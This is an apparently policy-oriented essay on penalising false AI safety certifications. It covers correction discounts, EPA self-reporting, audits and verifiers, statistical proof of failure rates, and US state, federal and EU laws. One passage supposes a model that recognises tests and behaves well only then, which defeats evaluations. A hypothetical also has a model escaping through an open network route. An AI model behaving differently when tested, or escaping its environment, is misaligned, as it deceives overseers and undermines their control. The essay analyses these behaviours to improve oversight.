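But a small discount gives the developer hardly any reason to look for faults after signing. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that an old certificate is false, a new $3 million test is worth running only if the reduced penalty is below $20 million. A penalty that low removes much of the developer's reason to test before signing. A regulator could avoid this conflict by reserving the large discount for developers that can show they tested before signing, but it would then have to judge whether that testing was good enough.

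A legislature can also make correction compulsory and add a penalty for concealment. A $300 million penalty for hiding a known error costs the developer $75 million on average, so it will accept a correction penalty of up to that amount. Without a discount, the concealment penalty would have to exceed $800 million to make the developer report. But a developer can only conceal an error it knows about. If correction costs $60 million and an undiscovered fault costs $50 million on average, the developer is better off not finding the fault. A duty to correct therefore needs a discount, or a separate duty to keep testing, so that developers still look for faults.

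### What companies told the EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered discounts of this kind since the 1990s. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds, reports and corrects its own breach of environmental law can avoid all of the part of the penalty that is based on the breach's gravity. If it found the breach by chance rather than through a systematic check, it can avoid 75% of that part. The EPA may still recover whatever the company saved through the breach, which reduces the incentive to break the law and report it later.

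The company normally has 21 days from discovery to report the breach and 60 to correct it. Discovery occurs when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a breach has, or may have, occurred. This test is stricter than the NRC's, under which a company has to volunteer information only after recognising its significance. At an AI developer, both periods would start when a network engineer saw the suspicious log entry, even if she never told her manager, but they would not start if nobody looked at the logs.

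The EPA excludes breaches that caused serious harm, repeat offences, and breaches that it or another regulator would probably have found soon anyway. Without the last exclusion, a company could wait until an inspector wrote to it and then confess. Companies House comes close to allowing this, because it imposes no financial penalty on anyone who takes "the required action" within 28 days of a warning. Its example is a company that filed a document late, but if the same rule covers false filings, a filer who isn't prosecuted can wait to be caught, correct the register and pay no penalty.

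By July 1999, about 485 organisations had reported breaches at more than 1,900 facilities under the EPA's policy. The agency treated this record as a success. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, questioned that view by comparing the breaches companies reported with those that ordinary enforcement uncovered. The reported breaches were usually minor and more often involved missing or faulty paperwork than illegal emissions (Pfaff et al., 2002, an earlier version of the study).

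One explanation is that companies come forward only when it is cheap. Correcting a form costs little, while a company that has run without pollution controls may have to buy the equipment and hand over the money it saved over the years. The EPA also withholds the discount for the most harmful breaches. But inspectors probably look for serious breaches, so some of the difference may come from how they choose cases. If AI developers behaved similarly, a regulator would receive many corrected version numbers and few reports of dangerous capabilities that tests had missed.

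Researchers disagree about whether enforcement encourages companies to confess. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that regulators had to devote substantial resources to enforcement before companies would disclose violations under the policy. This is what the formula predicts, since a company has no reason to pay *R* if *d* is close to zero. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that regulators had caught breaking the law, and found no sign that inspections increased its use. But the companies in the comparison group had probably been inspected more than most, which could have hidden the effect, so the study is weak evidence against Short and Toffel.

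### Making silence cost something

None of these devices helps if the developer declines to make a claim. The law can require one, but suppose it fines silent developers $30 million and accepts only the statement that the environment was isolated. A developer that sees a 90% chance of an open route expects to lose $30 million by staying silent, $28 million by testing first, and $25 million by signing without a test. So it signs a claim that it thinks is very likely false. A law that requires a certificate should therefore accept a truthful alternative, such as New York's acknowledgement of non-compliance, and should let the developer answer that it hasn't tested.

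The US Constitution also limits what the government can make a company say. Courts most readily accept rules requiring "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising, a phrase from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Two later cases show where courts may stop accepting such rules.

In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal appeals court in Washington reviewed a rule about minerals that might have financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. It required some companies to state, in a report to the SEC and on their websites, that their products had not been found to be "conflict free". The court held, two to one, that this requirement violated the First Amendment. The majority said that the more lenient test for required disclosures applied only to advertising and product labels, and objected that the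 phrase made companies accept moral blame for a war. The rest of the rule survived, including the duty to investigate where the minerals came from.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered provisions of a California law that made large social media companies report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that the provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they compelled companies to give opinions on contested political subjects. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce them.

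Neither case involved a safety test, and a court might well see a model's ability to help with a cyberattack as less political than hate speech. The safest requirement would cover facts, such as which tests the developer ran and the results. A law that made developers publish a statement that their model "poses a catastrophic risk" would look much more like the conflict-minerals label. The manufacturers in that case had suggested that the government instead compile its own list from the information companies submit. An AI regulator could similarly collect test results and publish its own conclusion, though it would need staff able to evaluate the results.

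### Devices that undo one another

A broad good-faith defence undoes strict liability. It excuses a developer that ran no tests but sincerely believed its certificate, so it rewards ignorance just as a knowledge standard does. Making the developer prove its good faith hardly helps, because a single witness can testify to an honest belief, and a developer that never tested has no results to contradict her. Section 11 avoids this by requiring a reasonable investigation as well as a belief.

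A due diligence defence can also make a correction discount ineffective. A developer that tested carefully owes nothing for its error, so a reduced penalty gives it no reason to report it. Under Section 11, the defence depends on what a director believed when the registration statement took effect, and a director who later learns of an error keeps the defence. Customers may rely on a safety certificate for months, so a law on these certificates should end the defence soon after the developer discovers the error. The EPA's 21-day limit would be reasonable.

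Compulsory retesting conflicts with a discount that follows the EPA's conditions, because the EPA gives no discount for breaches that a company finds through legally required monitoring. Under those conditions, a developer whose monthly test revealed an open route would pay $200 million if it reported the route, or $50 million on average if it hid the result. The regulator would have to extend the discount to required tests, or collect the results automatically so that the developer could not hide them.

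When penalties are heavier for deliberate lies than for honest errors, correcting a claim can be risky. A firm that reports an error in May may lead the regulator to an email showing that a manager knew about it in March, which would expose the firm to the heavier penalty. Only firms whose records contain no such evidence will report their errors. A regulator could promise to treat an error as honest if the firm reports it before anyone asks, but some deliberate liars would then escape the heavier penalty.

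Private lawsuits can remove the incentive to report that a discount creates. A reduced penalty of $49 million may be low enough to persuade the developer to report an error, but if the correction also gives customers the evidence to win $10 million in damages, reporting costs $59 million in total, which is more than hiding the error costs. The regulator can lower the penalty to $39 million, but this works only if it can predict the damages. The legislature could instead bar customers from using the correction as evidence, but the people who relied on the false certificate would then bear more of the loss.

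## How a false safety claim is found and proved

Even when a penalty needs no proof of intent, somebody has to discover that the statement was false. In the isolation example, that could mean finding evidence of the open route months after an engineer closed it. An outside auditor, an employee, an accident or a government inspection could reveal the false statement.

### Where the evidence comes from

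An outside auditor can read logs, question staff and repeat tests before anything goes wrong, but only as far as the developer gives it access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four assurance levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. Level 1 is the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

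Today's audits are therefore probably better at finding honest mistakes than lies, because a developer that believes its certificate is true has no reason to hide the connection logs. This strengthens the case for strict liability, since a rule that requires proof of intent leaves honest mistakes unpunished.

An audit can also miss a fault because of its timing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse when their assumptions stop being true. An annual audit in December would miss a route that was open for a week in May unless someone had kept that week's logs.

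Employees know about problems that an auditor would not think to ask about. Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent safety audits. Some of its donors work or used to work at AI companies, and he says in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that they "know where the bodies are buried". Under a rule that needs no proof of intent, one engineer with the firewall log may be able to prove the whole case, but the engineer with the best evidence may also be the one who misconfigured the firewall.

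Accidents reveal faults that everybody missed, but only when the faults cause visible trouble, and even then the regulator may not hear about them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred. In the engrossed version (the text before final passage), losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model left through the open route and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would count any loss of control.

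A government inspector can check certificates at random, so finding a false one does not depend on an accident or on someone coming forward. The Illinois text does not expressly give the state power to inspect. The federal bill would let a Commerce Department official order a new assessment of the largest developers at any time, including to verify earlier findings.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit has a 10% chance of exposing a false claim, an employee 8%, an inspection 5% and an accident 4%. If these chances are independent, the claim is exposed about 24% of the time, close to the one in four in the earlier calculations. But the auditor, the employee and the inspector may all need the same logs. If the developer keeps none, only the 4% chance from an accident may remain, and at the earlier stakes a developer facing that chance would sign a claim whether or not it was true.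 A duty to keep raw logs could therefore deter false claims more than a larger fine would. The record-keeping duties in these two texts mostly cover reports and the material that supports them.

### Proving that failures are rare

Some safety claims concern whether an open route existed, but many state a failure rate. Suppose a developer certifies that its safeguards fail on fewer than one in 1,000 harmful requests. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians treat 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure.

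To support a claim that its system fails on "fewer than one in 1,000" requests, the developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A system with a true failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 would pass that test only 5% of the time. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4,700 trials in total, and if two fail, about 6,300. The developer must also report every run, because with a true rate of exactly one in 1,000, it could repeat the 3,000 trials 14 times and have an even chance of getting at least one set without failures to publish.

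To prove the claim false, a regulator needs to find more failures than bad luck would explain. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, an inspector would see seven or more failures in 3,000 trials only about 3% of the time, so seven is a reasonable threshold. The table shows how often each side could prove its case with 3,000 trials.

| True failure rate | Is the claim true? | Developer gets a clean run | Inspector sees seven or more failures |
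|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Yes | 74% | Almost never |
| 1 in 2,000 | Yes | 22% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 500 | No | 0.2% | 39% |
| 1 in 200 | No | Almost never | 99% |

The burden of proof therefore matters even when nobody has to prove fault. If the regulator must prove the claim false, a developer whose failure rate is twice what it claimed will usually escape a penalty. Putting the burden on the developer means that even one whose failure rate is half what it claimed will usually lose unless it runs more trials. A civil court, with its lower standard of proof, might accept fewer than seven failures as proof that a claim is false, but it would also penalise more true claims.

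### Tests that do not resemble the danger

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 requests consist of 30 attack methods with 100 wordings of each, and each method works either in every wording or in none. The developer has then effectively run 30 independent trials, and a clean result shows only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

It also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but an attacker looks for a request that works and then reuses it. If safeguards fail once in 1,000 requests, even an attacker who only guesses has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. One who learns from each refusal should do better, so a claim about determined attackers needs evidence from teams that adapt their methods, with results stated in hours of effort.

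Models that recognise tests also break the assumption. Suppose a model notices nine tests in ten and behaves well whenever it does. Only about 300 of the 3,000 clean trials are then evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, so they support a bound of one in 100. If it notices every test, the trials support no bound. An inspector who repeats the developer's tests would get the same clean results and reach the same wrong conclusion. Records of real use are better evidence, but a developer has them only after release.

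### What an accident proves

If a developer certifies that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a serious attack within a year, and an attack follows, the certificate may still have been right. Among 1,000 models that each carried that risk, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be 63%.

The attack is still evidence that the developer understated the risk. Suppose the regulator had thought it 90% likely that the risk was one in 1,000, as the developer stated, and 10% likely that it was one in 20. After an attack, the probability that the developer understated the risk rises from 10% to 85%, which is enough for a civil court. If the only plausible alternative was instead a risk of one in 200, the probability rises to 36%. The attack is therefore stronger evidence against a developer whose estimate could have been badly wrong than against one whose evidence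 had already ruled out large errors.

Courts may find this hard to apply, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. If the attack has not been widely reported, a regulator could give the developer's original evidence to reviewers who don't know the outcome. It could also judge a developer's forecasts together. For example, a developer might give 100 separate risks a 1% chance each, and five of them might materialise. If the estimates were right, five or more would materialise less than one time in 250. The regulator could then show that the estimates were too low overall, even if it could not prove any particular one false.

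### Audit laws in Illinois and California

SB 315 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act on safety frameworks and transparency reports. That section also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the audit appears to include checking the developer's claims. The audit report must describe material deviations and assess internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it to certify the results.

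The Illinois Act fines developers for breaking its rules but sets no penalty for an auditor who certifies a false result, although other laws on fraud or negligence might apply. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and the state's right to see the report is also subject to redactions, so an official who suspects a false claim may be unable to read the part that would prove it.

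California's governor signed two related bills in September 2026. One, AB 1405, sets up a state register of auditors by 2029 and bans anyone not on it from selling audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the text, auditors must keep their supporting documents for ten years and describe the limits of each audit, including any gaps in the access they had. They also sign a statement that the audit followed the law's requirements, which could be true even if the audit reached the wrong answer.

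The second law, SB 813, lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The office of Sen. McNerney, the law's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary, and the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) confirms that no developer has to use one of these auditors. If a developer uses one and somebody later sues over harm, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

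| Law or bill | What the auditor or verifier signs | What it can lose under that law | Fault required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The results of the audit | Nothing specified | Not applicable |
| California AB 1405 | That the audit followed the law's rules | Its place on the register, after a chance to cure or contest | None stated |
| California SB 813 | No signature specified | Its state designation | The state has yet to write the procedures |
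| FRONTIER Act bill | That the report is accurate and omits nothing material | Its federal licence | None for several grounds |

For policing signed claims, a compliance audit, which checks whether a company followed its own rules, may be more useful than a test of whether its product is safe, because the audit compares a statement with a record. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, by a supporter of verifiers at the nonprofit Fathom, argues that AI needs the equivalent of an independent crash test. Such a test can show that a model is dangerous without showing that anyone made a false claim.

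### A verifier that loses its licence for being wrong

The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of check. Representatives Obernolte and Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers with at least $1 billion in recent AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it.

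Under the bill, the government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. To keep its licence, the verifier must prove that it had identified the defect and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure came from the developer not acting on that advice rather than from any weakness in the verifier's own work. Neither good faith nor reasonable care is a defence, so a verifier that used the best methods available would still lose its licence if it missed a danger nobody knew how to test for.

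This makes the verifier strictly liable and also puts the burden of proof on it. The rest of the bill is much more lenient toward verifiers. It forbids them to misstate material facts "knowingly", and protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The combination makes some sense, because a verifier that had to pay for a catastrophe would go bankrupt or refuse the work. Losing a licence costs it a known amount, and removes an unreliable verifier whether or not anyone was to blame.

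But the strict sanction applies to the wrong kind of statement. The bill calls mitigation acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a verifier can misjudge that without getting any fact wrong. The bill therefore applies a stricter standard to opinions than to facts, which is nearly the reverse of what *Omnicare* suggests. Because the definition refers to anticipated risks and benefits, a catastrophe would not by itself prove the verifier wrong, but the official deciding whether to revoke would know that it had happened.

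The rule would also discourage verifiers from correcting themselves. A verifier must tell the government within seven days if it finds that an earlier conclusion is no longer valid. Suppose it reports that it missed a defect, and the developer fixes the problem at once. Read literally, the rule would still require the verifier to lose its licence, because the models "have failed" and the developer did not ignore any advice. The regulations could soften this, but Congress would do better to exempt errors that the verifier reports first.

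Verifiers would have good reason to flag every weakness they could think of. The bill limits this by requiring the verifier to have identified the relevant defect and proposed an adequate remedy, so a general warning that safeguards may fail would not count. Verifiers might still meet the requirement by listing 200 specific weaknesses, which would make it hard for the developer to tell which ones mattered.

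### When the developer chooses its verifier

Developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives verifiers a financial reason to keep their standards low. The FRONTIER bill and the Illinois and California laws have rules against conflicts of interest. SB 315 and SB 813, for example, forbid fees that depend on the result. But a developer can still decline to renew an auditor's contract the next year after a bad report.

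Losing a licence is a strong deterrent only for a verifier with several clients. Suppose each client is worth $10 million to a verifier, and one of them will leave if it gets a bad report. A verifier with five clients keeps $40 million by reporting honestly. If it hides the problem, it keeps $50 million unless it is caught and loses everything. It does better to be honest if the chance of being caught is above one in five. A verifier with only that one client loses its whole business by being honest, so it gains from hiding the problem unless it is certain to be caught. Few developers are large enough to need a verifier under the federal bill, so some verifiers could easily depend on one client.

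Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a company it had audited for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would be simpler for the government to assign verifiers and collect the fees itself.

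AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. An insurer can also demand to see the logs before it sells a policy, which gives another way to find false claims. But the insurer loses nothing from a false certificate that harms nobody, and it cannot lose more than its capital in a catastrophe. Insurance would probably make audits more honest about common, moderate harms than about the rare, extreme harms that these laws address.

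### Employees who speak up

SB 315 bans retaliation against a "covered employee" who tells the state, a federal authority or a suitable superior that the developer has broken the Act, or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this, so she is still protected if she makes an honest mistake. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Officers and directors must see the reports every quarter, except reports that accuse them.

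The protection has large gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The network engineer who finds the open route may not qualify, and a contractor would not. The Act does not protect someone who goes to a journalist. The engrossed version does not include retaliation in its list of finable offences and gives employees no right to sue. An engineer who lost her job would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the new law leaves in place.

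California's AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees, who may be the first outsiders to see that a certificate is false, but only when they report that the auditor has broken the auditing law. If an employee discovers that the developer lied, and her own firm followed every rule, this provision does not protect her for reporting the developer.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and names Illinois's SB 315 among its targets. It doesn't mention whistleblower protections, so the Illinois ones might survive. But if the bill overrode the state's rules on safety claims, an employee could no longer rely on the protection for reporting a breach of the Illinois Act. She would have to show reasonable cause to believe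 in a specific and substantial danger, which is much harder than showing that a certificate was wrong.

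## What AI laws and bills now penalise

Three American states have passed laws against false statements by frontier AI developers, and Congress has a similar bill. None of them imposes strict liability for what a developer tells the public about catastrophic risk. Older consumer-protection laws come closer to doing so, and California used one in November 2026 to sue OpenAI, partly over the company's claims about isolated test environments.

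### SB 1047 and the fear of jail

California's SB 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, would have made developers of the largest models certify their safety work to a new state office. A developer that claimed an exemption because its model could not have hazardous capabilities would have had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. Other developers would have had to file an annual certificate of compliance, also under penalty of perjury, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

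Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, objected that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how other people would misuse their software. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie.

Wiener was right about honest mistakes. Perjury in California, like the federal crime, requires a wilful falsehood, and under the state's standard jury instructions, jurors must acquit a defendant who believed the statement was true, even if she was mistaken. The bill also protected a developer that claimed the exemption mistakenly but in good faith, if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied.

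The critics could have made a better argument from a section of California's Penal Code that treats "an unqualified statement of that which one does not know to be true" as equivalent to a known falsehood. A technology chief who certified that a test environment had no route to the internet, knowing that nobody had checked, might have risked prosecution. Her sincere belief in the claim would probably have protected her from conviction, but she would have had to persuade a jury that she held it, and she could have faced up to four years in prison if she failed.

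Wiener removed the perjury clause in August 2024. He said that opponents had misrepresented it and that civil penalties would deter lying well enough. The amended bill still required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. Wiener's narrower 2025 bill required no officer's signature.

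### The exception in SB 53

The narrower bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frontier AI framework.

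An earlier version of SB 53 contained no exception for honest error, so as written it would have imposed strict liability. The 5 September version exempted a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable under the circumstances. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists this exemption among several concessions to opponents. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, still opposed it.

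A statement must be both honest and reasonable to qualify for the exception. If the developer in the isolation example tested its network carefully but missed the open route, its false statement qualifies and it owes nothing. If it ran no test, it may have sincerely believed that the network was sealed, but a court could well find the statement unreasonable, which would make the developer liable even though it never lied. An executive who ignored an engineer's warning would be even less likely to qualify.

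The result is close to a negligence standard, so a developer can't protect itself by staying ignorant. How close depends on who has to prove the statement was reasonable. California courts usually expect the party that relies on an exception to prove it, which would put the burden on the developer, as section 11 of the Securities Act does. But the committee's analysis describes the exception as part of the definition, so that a "materially false or misleading statement" does not include a reasonable one made in good faith. On that reading, the attorney general would have to prove the statement was unreasonable. A court will probably have to decide who bears the burden in the first contested case.

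The fine is the weaker part of the law. If the state punishes one false statement in four, a $1 million fine costs the developer an average of $250,000 per false statement, which is too little to deter a false claim that wins a $20 million contract. The original $10 million fine would also have been too small. But a repeated statement might count as several violations, and a public finding that a company had misled people about catastrophic risk could cost it far more than the fine.

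SB 53's penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer can break the law's ban on false statements without risking a fine under it. Large developers can also be fined for failing to comply with their own framework, and the exception for reasonable, good-faith statements does not cover that failure. A company that promised to test every environment and honestly forgot one could be fined for breaking that promise, even if its public statement about the test was excusable. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to word the framework cautiously.

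### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version forbade only knowingly false statements, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The state then rewrote the Act on California's model and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The rewrite also appears to have replaced the knowledge requirement with California's ban and exception, which would make the New York rule easier to break.

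The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Pao and colleagues point out that the Act expressly forbids materially false or misleading statements in these submissions. Accuracy matters most here because outsiders cannot read the submissions and object to false claims.

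The engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315 uses nearly the same words as California for both the ban and the exception. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and has the same limits as in New York, $1 million and $3 million. Only the attorney general can sue, so a customer who relied on a false statement gets nothing under the bill. As in California, the fines apply only to large developers.

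The Illinois text contains one stricter rule. From 2027 a large developer must file a disclosure statement giving its names, offices, main owners and contact people. It can owe $1,000 for each day that it fails to correct false information in the statement, with no exception for good faith. Strict liability is hard to object to here because a company can easily check these details, but they matter little for safety.

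### A federal bill that asks for knowledge

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a higher degree of fault than the state laws do. A developer would have to publish a transparency report with each new model, including the results of its risk assessments. The developer could not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" in that report or knowingly convey a false impression. The bill also includes the states' exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

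The exception looks redundant, because a developer that knows its statement is inaccurate can hardly be acting in good faith. It might cover a deliberate simplification, such as a rounded figure. It would matter much only if a court took "knowingly" to mean that the developer knew it was making the statement, whether or not it knew the statement was wrong. That reading is unlikely, because the Supreme Court usually reads the word in criminal statutes as applying to the facts that follow it. So a developer that published a false claim about its network without testing would probably owe nothing under this provision, though California could penalise it.

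Connecticut now requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymized internal reports of catastrophic risk. These companies will find it harder than others to claim they didn't know about a risk that was in a summary their directors received.

The federal ban is broader than California's in that a false statement need not be material, so it would cover a knowingly false statement about which languages a model supports. But it is narrower in applying only to the transparency report, and not to the developer's framework, its incident reports, its confidential summaries of risk from internal use, or anything its executives say in interviews. A knowing and wilful lie in a filing to the federal government could still be a crime under the general law on false statements.

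Developers could pay up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues would count as a new violation. If a false sentence left on a website for 90 days is a continuing violation, the maximum fine is $90 million. A developer's lawyers would argue that it "made" the statement only once, on the day of publication. Congress should add a sentence to settle this, because the answer decides whether the fine matters to a large company.

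Elsewhere the bill does not require knowledge. The largest developers would have to send the government a report after each assessment by a licensed verifier, summarizing the verifier's findings and concerns. A material misrepresentation or omission in this report carries the same penalty of $1 million a day, with no mention of knowledge or good faith. The bill forbids verifiers from making such misrepresentations only if they do so "knowingly", so a court might infer that the drafters left the word out for developers on purpose.

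Strict liability is sensible here because the developer has the verifier's report and can check its own summary against it in an afternoon. The government has the same report, so it would notice a discrepancy without searching the developer's servers. The bill also applies strict liability to false registration details, with a penalty of $10,000 a day. Its drafters seem to have accepted liability for honest error where the facts are easy to check, but required proof that the developer knew a statement was false when the statement is about what its own model can do.

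### Signed declarations in Europe

The European Union's AI Act does require a signature, though mostly for other kinds of system. Under Article 47, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must declare that the system meets the Act's requirements. The declaration carries the signer's name, position and signature, and the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility". EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

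The EU AI Act sets no separate fine for a false declaration. If a provider's system falls short, regulators can fine the provider for breaking the underlying requirements, up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators can use the signature to identify whom to question, but the Act doesn't make that person pay. New York's financial regulator treats cybersecurity certificates in much the same way, starting from the firm's failure to comply.

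Article 99 also provides for fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for companies that give authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The provision does not mention fault, which suggests that none is required, but the same article lists "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement" among the factors that determine a fine. EU data-protection law has nearly identical wording. In a 2023 case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, the EU's highest court held that regulators could fine a company under that law only for an intentional or negligent breach. If the court reads the AI Act in the same way, a company that took proper care over its answer would not be fined.

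Frontier developers come mainly under Article 101, which covers general-purpose models. The European Commission can fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the rules or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. This fault standard is close to SB 53's, but the maximum fine is far higher, at €15 million or 3% of turnover. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Unlike California's ban, the provision on incorrect information covers answers to the regulator but not what a chief executive tells a newspaper.

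### Laws that cover every company's claims

American companies were liable for misleading safety claims before any state passed an AI law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer-protection law, can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something material. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. How much evidence is enough depends on the product, what would happen if the claim were false, what customers gain if it is true, what the research would cost, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that says "tests prove" something must have the tests. Like Canada's rule on environmental claims, this requirement can apply to a claim that turns out to be true. A developer that advertised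 a sealed test environment without checking that it was sealed could be liable even if it was.

In November 2024 the FTC brought a case of this kind against Evolv, a company that sells AI-based weapons scanners to schools and stadiums. Evolv had advertised that its scanners would detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. According to the FTC, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student used to stab another student in 2022, and after the school raised the sensitivity, about half of the alarms were false. In a settlement, Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts, but it paid no fine.

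The remedy is typical, since the FTC can't normally fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It obtains an order and can then seek more than $50,000 each time the company breaches it. A developer that has made misleading claims for a year may therefore only have to promise to stop.

The FTC finds it easiest to act on numerical claims. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing found 53% on general-purpose content. The FTC didn't need to prove what Workado's managers had believed. It is harder to say what evidence experts would consider reasonable for a claim that a model gives an attacker no useful help with a new kind of weapon.

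California's Unfair Competition Law works similarly. The state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public. A company's good faith is no defence, though a court can consider wilfulness when it sets the penalty. The maximum is $2,500 per violation, which can add up to a large total. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, calculated at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications.

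The table compares these rules. For the states, it gives the treatment of catastrophic-risk statements and leaves out registration details.

| Law or bill | Who speaks | Who signs | Statements covered | Fault required | Defence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, before August 2024 (vetoed) | Developers of the largest models | A senior officer, on the annual certificate | Claims to an exemption, annual compliance | Knowledge | Honest belief | Four years in prison |
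| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Nobody | Catastrophic risk, its management, and large developers' compliance with their frameworks | Close to negligence | Good faith and reasonableness together | $1m per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developers | Apparently nobody | Reports to the state, and apparently the same subjects as in California | Apparently close to negligence | Apparently as in California | $1m, then $3m |
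| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Only the outside auditor | As in California | Close to negligence | As in California | $1m, then $3m, large developers only |
| FRONTIER Act bill, transparency reports | Frontier developers | Nobody | Anything the report must contain | Knowledge | Good faith and reasonableness together | $1m per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act bill, post-assessment reports | The largest developers | Only the verifier, on its own assessment and opinion | The developer's summary of the verifier's findings | None stated | None stated | $1m per violation per day |
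| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | A named person, for the provider | Compliance, and replies to authorities | Probably negligence | Probably due care | €15m or 3% of turnover, or €7.5m or 1% for incorrect replies |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers | Nobody | Replies to the Commission | Negligence or intent | Due care | €15m or 3% of turnover |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Most businesses | Nobody | Material claims to customers | None | Good faith is no defence | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it |
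| California Unfair Competition Law | Any business | Nobody | Claims likely to deceive the public | None | Good faith is no defence | $2,500 per violation |

### Enforcement so far

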